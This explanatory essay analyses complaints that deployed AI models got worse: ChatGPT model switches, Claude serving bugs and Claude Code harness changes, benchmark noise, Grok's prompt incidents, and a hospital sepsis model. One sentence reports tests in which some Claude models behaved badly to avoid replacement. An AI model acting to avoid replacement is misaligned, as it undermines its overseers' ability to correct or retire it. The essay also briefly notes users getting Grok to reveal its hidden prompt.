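OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within days because it had never stopped running the model for API customers. Being able to go back makes a replacement much less of a gamble, which a variant of van Ours's model of football managers can show. Suppose the current model's quality is μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a replacement's quality is equally likely to be anywhere on that scale. If the developer can't go back, a replacement is worth 0.5 on average. If it can, it keeps whichever model turns out better:

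value of a reversible replacement = μ × μ + (1 − μ²) ÷ 2 = (1 + μ²) ÷ 2

The first term covers the cases in which the replacement is worse, which have probability μ and in which the developer returns to the old model, worth μ. The second covers the cases in which the replacement is better. When μ is 0.6, keeping the old model is worth 0.6, an irreversible replacement 0.5 and a reversible one 0.68, so the developer should try the new model only if it can go back. The calculation assumes that switching causes no disruption and that the developer soon learns which model is better. In August 2025 switching disrupted many users, and they disagreed about which model was better.

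Anthropic has gone furthest in promising to keep this option open. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, it promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include the loss to research and to users who value a particular model, tests in which some Claude models behaved badly to avoid replacement, and, more speculatively, the possibility that models have welfare of their own. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences, but did not commit to acting on them.

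Offering a model to the public costs much more than storing its weights. Anthropic estimates that the cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves, and gives this as its reason for retiring models. Its promise to keep the weights therefore lets it bring a model back, but doesn't entitle users to access it. In February 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* announced that Opus 3, which the company had retired on 5 January, would stay available to all paying users of its chatbot, and to API users on request. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users loved it, and made no such promise for other models.

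The usefulness of a saved model also depends on which version is saved. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it announced no changes to the API, but on 17 February it removed the API's "latest" version of GPT-4o, which had tracked the one in ChatGPT. Wu notes that the most recent fixed version still available dates from November 2024. OpenAI may well have kept the later weights, but outside researchers can no longer test the GPT-4o that people were trying to save.

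## Complaints about Claude in 2025 and 2026 whose causes lay outside the model

In both ChatGPT episodes, OpenAI had changed the model itself. Users of Anthropic's model Claude made similar complaints in August and September 2025, and again in March and April 2026, but Anthropic found those faults in the harness, outside the model's weights. The 2025 faults were in the software that ran Claude on the company's servers. The 2026 faults were in Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude read files, edit programs and run commands.

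### Three serving bugs in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and users are supposed to get equally good answers from all three. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that kept Claude from meeting this standard.

On 5 August Anthropic began mistakenly sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

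About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each user sends many requests. If someone starts 50 conversations and each has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%. The routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had long runs of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

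A second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic put a faulty configuration on its TPU servers. The configuration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled back the configuration.

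The remaining bug was in how the servers picked each token. Claude's weights produce a probability for every possible next token, and the server chooses at random among the most likely ones. On TPUs, Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find these. Because of a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, this method sometimes returned completely wrong results, and the most likely token could disappear from the list. If the weights give the right token a probability of 97% and the server loses that token, it has to choose among the tokens that share the other 3%, so it produces a wrong answer even though the weights strongly favored the right token.

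An earlier workaround had hidden this fault. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and added the workaround. Engineers later found that the model calculated probabilities in 16 bits but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits, so parts of the system could identify different tokens as the most likely. On 26 August 2025 Anthropic deployed a fix for this precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the fault in the approximate method.

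That fault was hard to diagnose because it came and went depending on which operations ran just before or after, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code for that model on 4 September. It rolled back the code for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports consistent with the bug. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4, but rolled back that model's code as a precaution. It then switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens, which was slightly less efficient.

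### Why the tests missed them

Anthropic checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers, and releases them to a small "canary" group first. None of this caught the bugs. Willison (2025) quotes part of Anthropic's explanation, that Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". If Claude writes a line of broken code, sees the error and corrects it, a test that scores only the finished program will record a success, even though the user saw the mistake.

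Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. If a model normally scores 70% on a test with one request per task, and 0.8% of the requests go to the wrong server, its score drops by less than 0.6 points even if every misrouted request fails. The scores that Bjarnason and colleagues recorded varied by more than that from run to run, so a single run would not reveal such a small drop. A test also can't detect misrouting unless its requests pass through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

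A unit test, which checks one small piece of a program against a known answer, might have caught the compiler fault sooner. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests". Such a test could have compared the approximate method's list of likely tokens with the exact list, so it would not have depended on Claude failing a task. It would have needed to cover the right conditions, since the fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations.

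Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't see the bad answers people were describing. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, because such changes were routine.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

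Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the 2026 complaints to three changes meant to make Claude Code faster or less wordy.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, which controls how long Claude thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less intelligent. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a selector to show them how to raise the effort, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and now calls it "the wrong tradeoff".

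On 26 March Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume an old session. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can refer back to why it made each edit. Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, but a bug caused it to do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but no longer had its reasons for what it was doing, which made it forgetful and repetitive. The bug also stopped the system from reusing stored text, and Anthropic believes this is why some people reached their usage limits unusually fast.

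The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. Engineers later had Claude review the faulty code with the surrounding code for context, and Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

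Anthropic made the last change on 16 April, the day it released Opus 4.7. The new model was wordy, so Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and normally to 100 words in a final reply. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

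The more evaluations a company runs, the more likely it is that one will drop by chance. Anthropic did not publish how many evaluations it ran or how much their scores usually vary. But two models showed the same drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and removing one line from a prompt has almost no downside, so Anthropic was right to act without waiting for more proof.

### How separate faults looked like one decline

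The three changes were in force on the following dates, according to Anthropic. Some users would still have had a change on the day Anthropic switched it off.

| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Lost reasoning | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | No | No | No |
| 16–19 April | No | No | Yes |

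Few users would have experienced all of these problems. Users who had manually set the effort to high would not have noticed the first change, and those who always finished work in one sitting would not have encountered the caching bug. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that users reported "wildly different symptoms". Complaints of forgetfulness and of shallow answers could both be accurate, but together they sounded like a vague feeling that Claude had become stupid.

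The overlap also made repairs look less effective than they were. Anthropic restored the higher effort on 7 April, but a user who returned to an old session the next day would have found Claude Code still forgetful and would naturally have concluded that the change had not helped.

In both years the early complaints resembled the ordinary variation in user feedback. Chance alone produces many sincere complaints. Suppose Claude fails one task in ten, and a million people each give it ten tasks a week. In any week about 13,000 of them will see four or more failures, even if the model has not changed. Many will reasonably feel that it has got worse, and most of them will think it has recovered the following week, because of regression to the mean.

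A developer learns little from the existence of complaints, but more from a sudden rise in their number or from many people describing the same odd symptom. Thai characters in an English answer are strong evidence of a fault even if only a few people report them, because ordinary bad luck would not produce them. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company's log of the first incident, credits "detailed community reports" with helping to identify and isolate the bugs. In the 2026 postmortem, Anthropic likewise thanks users who posted specific, reproducible examples.

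Long records are even more useful because they can show when behaviour changed, which a screenshot of one bad answer cannot. *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (ice-ice-bear, 2026) mentions an audit by one user, Stella Laurenzo, that covered 6,852 session files and 234,000 of Claude's tool calls.

### Why older weights would not have helped

Restoring an earlier model would have repaired none of these faults, though it would have been an understandable response to either wave of complaints. The compiler fault affected Haiku 3.5, a model from 2024, and probably the even older Opus 3. A user who switched from Sonnet 4 back to either model could have encountered this fault, which Anthropic was never able to reproduce in Sonnet 4.

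In April 2026, Claude Code got Opus 4.7 and the length-limit instruction on the same day, so anyone who noticed worse code that week would probably have blamed the new model. But the instruction also applied to Opus 4.6 and lowered its score on the same evaluation. A user who switched back to Opus 4.6 would still have had the instruction and would have lost whatever Opus 4.7 did better.

Anthropic's three changes in 2026 did not affect direct use of the models through the API. If the same model did well through the API and badly in Claude Code, the fault was probably in Claude Code. But someone who tested only through the API would have found nothing wrong and might have told Claude Code users that they were imagining the problem.

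Anthropic says it could "immediately confirm" that its API and the systems that run the model were unaffected, but outsiders can't check this. The 2025 bugs had shown that those systems can be faulty while the company's tests look normal, so the assurance depends on the quality of those tests. Anthropic's account of the faults in Claude Code is a better reason to accept its explanation, because it gives each fault a date and a mechanism that would produce the problems people reported.

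Reversing the harness changes removed the known faults, but Anthropic has not published scores showing how much users' results improved. The 3% figure covers only the length limit. The postmortem gives no comparable number for the caching bug, which may have been worse for the people it affected.

Staff testing missed some of these problems partly because employees were not always using the same product as customers. Anthropic has promised to have more employees use the exact public version of Claude Code, to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and to release changes gradually when they might make Claude less capable.

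### The charge that Anthropic dismissed its users

In 2025, some users suspected Anthropic was deliberately making Claude worse to save money. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes speculation that the company was throttling Claude or had quietly changed its models. Anthropic replied that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and that bugs alone had caused the problems.

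Users were angrier in 2026. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Executives later said the performance issues came from changes made to reduce delays and respond to feedback about token use, and that the public changelog had listed those changes. Some users said they felt "gaslit". Muratcan Koylan, an engineer at Sully.ai, said people had been made to question the quality of their own work.

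Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been open. It told Nolan that the issues had specific technical causes, that it had documented them in full, and that it had shipped the fixes. It had also announced the change inside Claude Code when it lowered the effort setting.

The users' complaint is still partly fair. An announced change to the effort setting did not explain why Claude was losing its reasoning, and pointing to the changelog implied that the company already understood the problem. Until it found the cause, Anthropic could have said that it had neither reproduced a fault nor ruled one out. Its statement that it never intentionally degrades its models is true of the weights, which it did not change, but it knowingly chose a default that its own tests had rated slightly less intelligent.

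Anthropic was short of computing power at the time and told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. Lower effort and shorter replies would have saved computing power as well as users' time, so the suspicion that Anthropic was cutting costs had some basis. But those savings don't show that cost was the motive, and the caching bug increased the computing load by making servers process text they could otherwise have reused.

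Some of the figures quoted against Claude were weak evidence of a decline. Nolan cites tests by Veracode, a security company, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, against 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These rates are almost identical, and they compare different models rather than the same model over time. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, reported a 47% drop in code quality, measured by defects, security issues and completed tasks. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether his team gave Claude the same work before and after.

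### Complaints when nothing has changed

People also complain of decline when the developer can find no fault. Willison (2024) quotes an August 2024 statement in which Anthropic said it had seen reports of less helpful answers, but its initial investigation had found no widespread issue. The company also said it had not changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the software that ran it. The events of 2025 make that statement less reassuring, since investigators can miss a real fault, but an unchanged system is still a strong reason to look for other explanations.

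Users now complain soon after a release. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collects comments from users who called Claude Fable 5.1 a step backwards within two days of its release on 1 September 2026, though others defended it. In July, Grush had written in *I used to love Claude* (2026) that Claude increasingly misread his intentions and suspected him of asking about something nefarious. Users can't tell whether Anthropic caused such a change by retraining the model or by adding a filter around it. Reports like these may describe a real fault, a deliberate change that some people dislike, or a chance run of bad responses over a few days.

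*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence that users' standards also change. It analyzes votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The researchers kept only the votes in which both models were fixed versions, which left 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

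For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in mid-2023 and at least 50 in 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Their explanation uses a simple model of a vote. If the voter sees two answers of quality qA and qB, and r is the lowest quality the voter will accept, then:

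the voter rejects both answers if max(qA, qB) < r

Suppose two answers are worth 6 and 7 out of 10. A voter with a standard of 6.5 picks the better one. If the standard rises to 7.5, the same voter rejects both but would still consider the second better. Rising standards should therefore increase rejections without changing which model wins. This happened in 2024, when visitors cast more than 90% of the votes. Rejections rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the remaining votes did not change.

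Voters whom the site could follow for at least a month became harsher, so the trend was not just due to different people voting. Newcomers were also harsher on their first vote the later they arrived. Harder questions don't seem to explain the trend, since the rise was 1.63 points a month after adjusting for the language, content and difficulty of the requests, and 1.30 points for easy requests in English.

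The data contain no text, so the requests may have become harder in ways the labels don't capture. The site identified voters by network address, which several people can share. Chen and colleagues also can't tell whether people wanted more from the models or had become better at spotting mistakes. The votes end in August 2024, so standards may be rising at a different rate now.

At that rate, if a developer changed nothing, outright rejections would rise by about 10 percentage points over six months but by less than one point over two weeks. Rising standards can therefore explain slowly growing discontent, but not a surge like the one on 29 August 2025.

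Chen and colleagues also removed most of the drift. For each of 18 models, they measured how much harsher voters had become toward pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted this from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could do something similar by asking users to judge an old, fixed version alongside the current one. If both seem to get worse, the users' standards have probably risen.

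That method could fail if both versions run on the same faulty servers. Both would then get worse, and the developer would wrongly blame users for a problem caused by a bug. Answers saved before the fault are a safer reference because the fault cannot change them.

Users' requests can also drift away from what a model learned to handle. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models trained on requests from an earlier period with models trained on requests from the test period. The earlier models lost more often as the number of months between the two periods grew. Restoring older weights could therefore make the drift worse.

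### Repeated tests of the same model

Repeating a test can show whether a model has declined only if the test is repeated exactly. In April 2026 BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and that Anthropic had "nerfed" (weakened) it. According to Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized*, the computer scientist Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks included in both runs, the score had barely changed. If those six still averaged about 83%, the 24 new ones must have averaged about 65%, so the new tasks were probably harder.

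*Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) reported the dispute on 13 April. According to Anthropic, none of the three Claude Code changes was in effect that day. The accusation spread easily because Claude Code's users had real grievances, but the BridgeBench measurement did not support them.

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models the same set of roughly 100 short tasks, such as naming a bird from a photograph or decoding a word. It tested most models daily from 17 to 31 August 2026 and the more expensive ones less often. Scores varied enough from day to day to change the models' ranking, but no model's scores consistently rose or fell.

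Cummins-Mburu and colleagues suggest that these movements may mean models "both progress and degrade" after release. Chance is a simpler explanation. If an unchanged model gets 70% of about 100 tasks right on average, random variation in its answers could give its daily scores a standard deviation of up to about 4.5 points. Two weeks of such results can rule out a collapse in performance, but not a fault as small as the misrouting of early August 2025.

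A trial run in July may have detected a real change in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The model seemed to get worse over a few days, and on 29 July OpenAI reported that it had changed the model after release. The dip came before the announcement, so it can't have been a reaction to the news. But it was one dip on a small test, and when 16 models are tracked, one will sometimes dip by chance.

Outside testers also need to know which model they are testing. Comparisons of named models, like those in *The Batch*, rely on the name identifying the weights, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Fable 5 refused some test prompts or passed them to the less capable Opus 4.8. If that happened more often, Fable 5's scores could fall without any change to its weights.

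## How xAI explained Grok's failures in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI traced three failures of its chatbot Grok in 2025 to the harness, as Anthropic did with the faults in Claude. Grok answers questions on Musk's social network X whenever a user tags it, so its mistakes are public. The company blamed a new employee in February, an unauthorised change in May and outdated code in July. It was probably right each time about which part of the harness had failed, but it explained much less about how the faulty instructions had reached the public.

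### The three incidents

In February, days after xAI released Grok 3, users found a line in its system prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that an employee had added the line without asking for confirmation. He said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", that Musk had played no part, and that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

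At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in replies about baseball, video games and television. Newsday (2025) reports that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?", and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. The replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and someone deleted many of them. Late the next day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee it did not name.

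The July incident began over the weekend of 5–6 July, when xAI deliberately instructed Grok to assume that the media's subjective viewpoints were biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate. At about 11 p.m. Pacific on 7 July, an update to the code that feeds instructions to Grok on X accidentally added old instructions that xAI had stopped using. By the next day, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes Grok linking a Jewish surname to hatred of white people. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X that afternoon and published its explanation three days later.

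| Incident | What changed | How long it lasted | What xAI blamed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | A line in the system prompt | Start time not published | A new employee | Removed the line |
| May | The system prompt on X | Less than a day | An unauthorised change | Restored the prompt, began publishing prompts, promised stricter review and 24-hour monitoring |
| July | Old instructions added to Grok on X | About 16 hours | Code "upstream" of the bot | Deleted the instructions, restructured the code, added tests |

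### Evidence for xAI's account

xAI tested its diagnosis most directly in July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its statement that engineers ran ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and comparing the results. They identified three passages as the cause. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and be engaging. In a thread full of abuse, this amounts to an instruction to join in. After deleting the passages, xAI ran simulations of the posts that had provoked Grok and reported that it had fixed the problem.

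The timing also supports xAI's explanation. At 11 p.m. in California, it was 8 a.m. the next day in Poland. 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video reconstruction, shows Grok answering political questions neutrally on Monday and hurling obscene insults at a Polish politician on Tuesday morning. By most accounts, the deliberate changes were already in effect on Monday, so they can't explain the sudden shift on their own.

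xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" and that its other Grok services were unaffected. As with Claude Code, good behaviour elsewhere from the same weights would point to the harness. But Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, discusses a theory that the bot on X was already running Grok 4, which xAI did not officially launch until 9 July. In that case the bot and the other services may have had different weights, and the comparison shows much less.

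Musk gave a different account on 12 July. Maginative (2025) quotes him as saying that he had spent hours on the system prompt but found "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both accounts could be partly right, since the old instructions may have triggered behaviour that the model had learned from hateful text. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, the researcher Messing considers whether Grok's training data was becoming more hateful, but a gradual change in the data would not explain such an abrupt change in behaviour. Outsiders can partly test whether Grok's training contributed by giving the three published passages to another company's model. If that model does not start praising Hitler, Grok's training was probably part of the cause.

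There is good evidence that the prompt caused the earlier incidents. Users could read the February instruction, and it described exactly what Grok was doing. In May, Golbeck noticed that Grok kept making nearly identical points whatever people asked, although chatbots' answers normally vary, and concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the answer and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended. Grok even brought up South African politics in answers about baseball, which is unlikely to have been part of a planned campaign.

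The public has almost no evidence about who was responsible for the edits. To show that an employee acted alone, xAI would need to publish a record of who wrote and approved each change and whether anyone had asked for it. Dismissing the employee would not have settled the question, because a dismissal can reassure outsiders even if it doesn't remove the cause.

### Evidence that xAI deflected blame

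Babuschkin's remark about OpenAI looks like scapegoating. Musk was publicly feuding with OpenAI, and an employee's previous job doesn't explain how one person's edit reached millions of users. The account was also incomplete, because The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that the edit was missed in a review before a larger update went live. If so, at least one other person had a chance to stop it.

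By April, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder infers from the consistency of the new answers that xAI had altered the model deliberately. An ordinary update could also have had this effect, so the evidence is only suggestive. Either way, Grok's answers had moved closer to what the February instruction was meant to achieve, and the employee's edit could not explain that change.

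The May edit matched Musk's opinions too. He had long accused South African politicians of promoting "white genocide", and he was posting about it more that week, as the United States took in a group of white South Africans as refugees. This doesn't show that he ordered the change, since an employee hoping to please him might have made it unasked. In that case, xAI's description of the edit as unauthorised would be true but would leave out the most likely reason for it.

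The February employee may have broken xAI's rules about permission, but the edit was much like later ones that the company approved. Using the prompt to steer Grok's politics was normal practice at xAI, and the company did it openly in July. The Decoder describes New York Times tests in which xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right by 11 July on more than half the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on subjects such as abortion.

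The statement about July did not mention the deliberate changes made that weekend. xAI had removed the "politically incorrect" line on the day of the antisemitic posts, so it presumably suspected the line at first. Its ablations may have shown that the line was harmless, but xAI never published the results. The Decoder later found a similar permission in Grok 4's prompt. If xAI had good evidence that such a line was harmless, keeping it was defensible, and xAI could have addressed the obvious suspicion by publishing that evidence.

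The "scapegoat" label fits xAI's explanations only loosely. In scapegoating theory, the person removed did not cause the failure, whereas the employees probably did make the edits and the old code probably did set off the July posts. But xAI did deflect the question of why its procedures had allowed three such failures in five months.

### What outsiders could check

In February, users discovered the instruction by getting Grok to reveal its prompt. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. This made some of xAI's claims easier to check, but only if the published prompt was the one in use.

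In July, Willison noticed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people who are politically correct did not appear anywhere in the published history of Grok's prompts. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live. xAI's explanation could still be true, since the old instructions may date from before it began publishing prompts. Another of those instructions, which told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not defer blindly to mainstream authority, matches the prompt that xAI published in May. This is modest evidence that the instructions were left over, as xAI claimed, and not made up.

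The published prompt may have misled people. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) and NPR both linked the antisemitic posts to the prompt's new "politically incorrect" line. If xAI's ablations were sound, the main cause was a different set of instructions that nobody outside the company could see.

Readers also can't learn anything about retraining from the prompts. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for more openness about xAI's other ways of controlling Grok. DiResta, who studies online manipulation, wanted companies to disclose when they adjust a model by hand in response to the news and to keep audit trails of its outputs, and warned that publishing prompts could be "transparency theater". An archive of Grok's replies with exact times would have been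 especially useful in July, because any antisemitic posts from before 11 p.m. on 7 July would have shown that the old code was not the only cause, but X deleted many of the posts.

### Blameless postmortems

Software engineers have an established way to investigate failures like these, the blameless postmortem, in which they ask why the system let somebody make a mistake instead of who made it. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from its handbook on running large computer systems, warns that incidents "may recur ad infinitum" without a formal way of learning from them. In a passage quoted in the article *Blameless Post Mortems*, the handbook explains that investigators assume everyone had good intentions and acted reasonably on what they knew, because people who fear punishment will hide problems.

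The February incident was well suited to a blameless investigation because, by Babuschkin's account, the employee thought the change would help. Such an investigation would have examined how an edit could reach the public without approval, whether reviewers saw the line, and what would stop the next person from doing the same. Babuschkin instead said that "the system is working as it should" because users had found the line and xAI had removed it, which counts the public as part of quality control.

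The approach is harder to apply when someone has acted deliberately. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes a May statement in which xAI said that the person responsible had "circumvented" its review process. An investigator can't assume good intentions in such a case, and the company may need to discipline someone. But a commenter on *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?* rightly notes that malice often has systemic causes too. A review process that one employee can bypass needs repair, whatever the employee's motive.

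Review rules are also weak protection against the people who run the company. If an owner or senior manager orders a change, the staff meant to block it work for that person. The company can then use a blameless account to avoid saying who gave the order. Investigators can describe honest mistakes without naming anyone, but they should still record who authorised each decision.

The July statement was blameless only in that it accused no one. xAI did not explain why unused instructions were still in the code, or why Grok kept posting until 3:13 p.m. when staff had noticed the problem that morning. It also did not say whether anyone had reviewed the update or tested the full set of instructions that Grok would receive. Grok's praise for Hitler was a clear sign of a safety problem, and xAI could have switched off the replies before understanding the cause.

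xAI could have recorded the exact instructions sent to the model and raised an alarm whenever they differed from the approved version. This simple safeguard should have caught the May and July changes within minutes, but it would have caught the February edit only if nobody had approved it.

### Whether the failures recurred

The May incident is strong evidence that xAI had not fixed the problem behind the February one. If the same employee made both edits, that person could still change the prompt without permission. If a different employee made the second edit, unfamiliarity with the company's culture was never the main problem. Either way, xAI needed to control who could change the prompt.

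The July failure is a weaker test of the remedies xAI promised in May, because xAI did not describe the July update as unauthorised. Stricter rules about who may edit the prompt would not necessarily stop old instructions from returning through the code. Monitoring should have caught the problem whatever its cause, but 80,000 Hours points out that the promised 24-hour team missed the change overnight.

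A quiet period after a remedy would not have proved much either. Suppose unauthorised edits cause a public scandal once every three months on average, roughly the gap between February and May, and occur independently of one another. The chance of seeing none over the next t months, even if the company fixes nothing, is:

probability of no incident = e^(−t/3)

That is about 37% after three months and 5% after nine. A company would need to go most of a year without an incident to have good evidence that its remedy had worked.

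Deleting the July instructions did not remove all their effects. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of why Grok 4, asked for its surname a week later, might answer "MechaHitler". It had no surname, so it searched the web and found the viral posts about the earlier failure. Asked for its opinions, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said. 80,000 Hours wrongly says that xAI never explained this. xAI told Grok to rely on independent analysis and published the new prompt, so outsiders could at least see the change. Restoring an earlier harness doesn't remove what a model has already posted, and a model that searches the web may find those posts.

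xAI had also released Grok 4 without a safety report, which Samuel Marks, a researcher at its rival Anthropic, called "reckless" in comments quoted by Fortune (2025). The company published one in August.

In January 2026, X users had Grok edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. xAI restricted the feature after governments in several countries objected. Grok had done what users asked without any rogue edit or forgotten code, so this was not a repeat of the same technical fault. But Musk had described the July bot as "too compliant to user prompts", which fits the image scandal better than xAI's official explanation. Deleting three passages had removed one reason for Grok to go along with abusive requests, but other reasons evidently remained.

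xAI had a different kind of failure in July 2026. Willison reports in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* that the company's programming tool could upload everything in the folder where a user ran it, and one user said it had taken passwords and private documents. xAI disabled the feature and published the tool's code, and Musk promised to delete the data. Outsiders can now inspect the code, as they could Grok's prompts once those were published, but a check before release could have prevented the uploads.

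## A sepsis warning model that hospitals switched off or replaced

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could each change any part of the systems that had disappointed their users. An organisation that uses another company's model can adjust some settings, switch the model off or move to another version, but it usually depends on the supplier for new weights. Hundreds of American hospitals have been in this position with the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns clinicians that a patient may be developing sepsis.

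### How the alerts reach clinicians

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. About a third of patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment improves the chance of survival, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals, released the first version of its sepsis warning model in 2018.

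Version 1 is a logistic regression. It multiplies each relevant item in a patient's record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 minutes. When the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, an alert prompts a clinician to consider treating the patient for sepsis.

Epic supplies the model's weights, but the hospital controls much of the harness, including the alert threshold, who receives the alerts, and whether alerts are muted for a few hours after a false alarm. A lower threshold catches more sepsis cases but causes more false alarms.

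### Michigan switches off the alerts

The University of Michigan Hospital deactivated the model in April 2020, a few weeks into the Covid-19 pandemic, because it was producing spurious alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that this drift occurred because the pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and, with them, the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. The hospital's clinical AI committee, which one of the letter's authors chaired, made the decision to deactivate the model.

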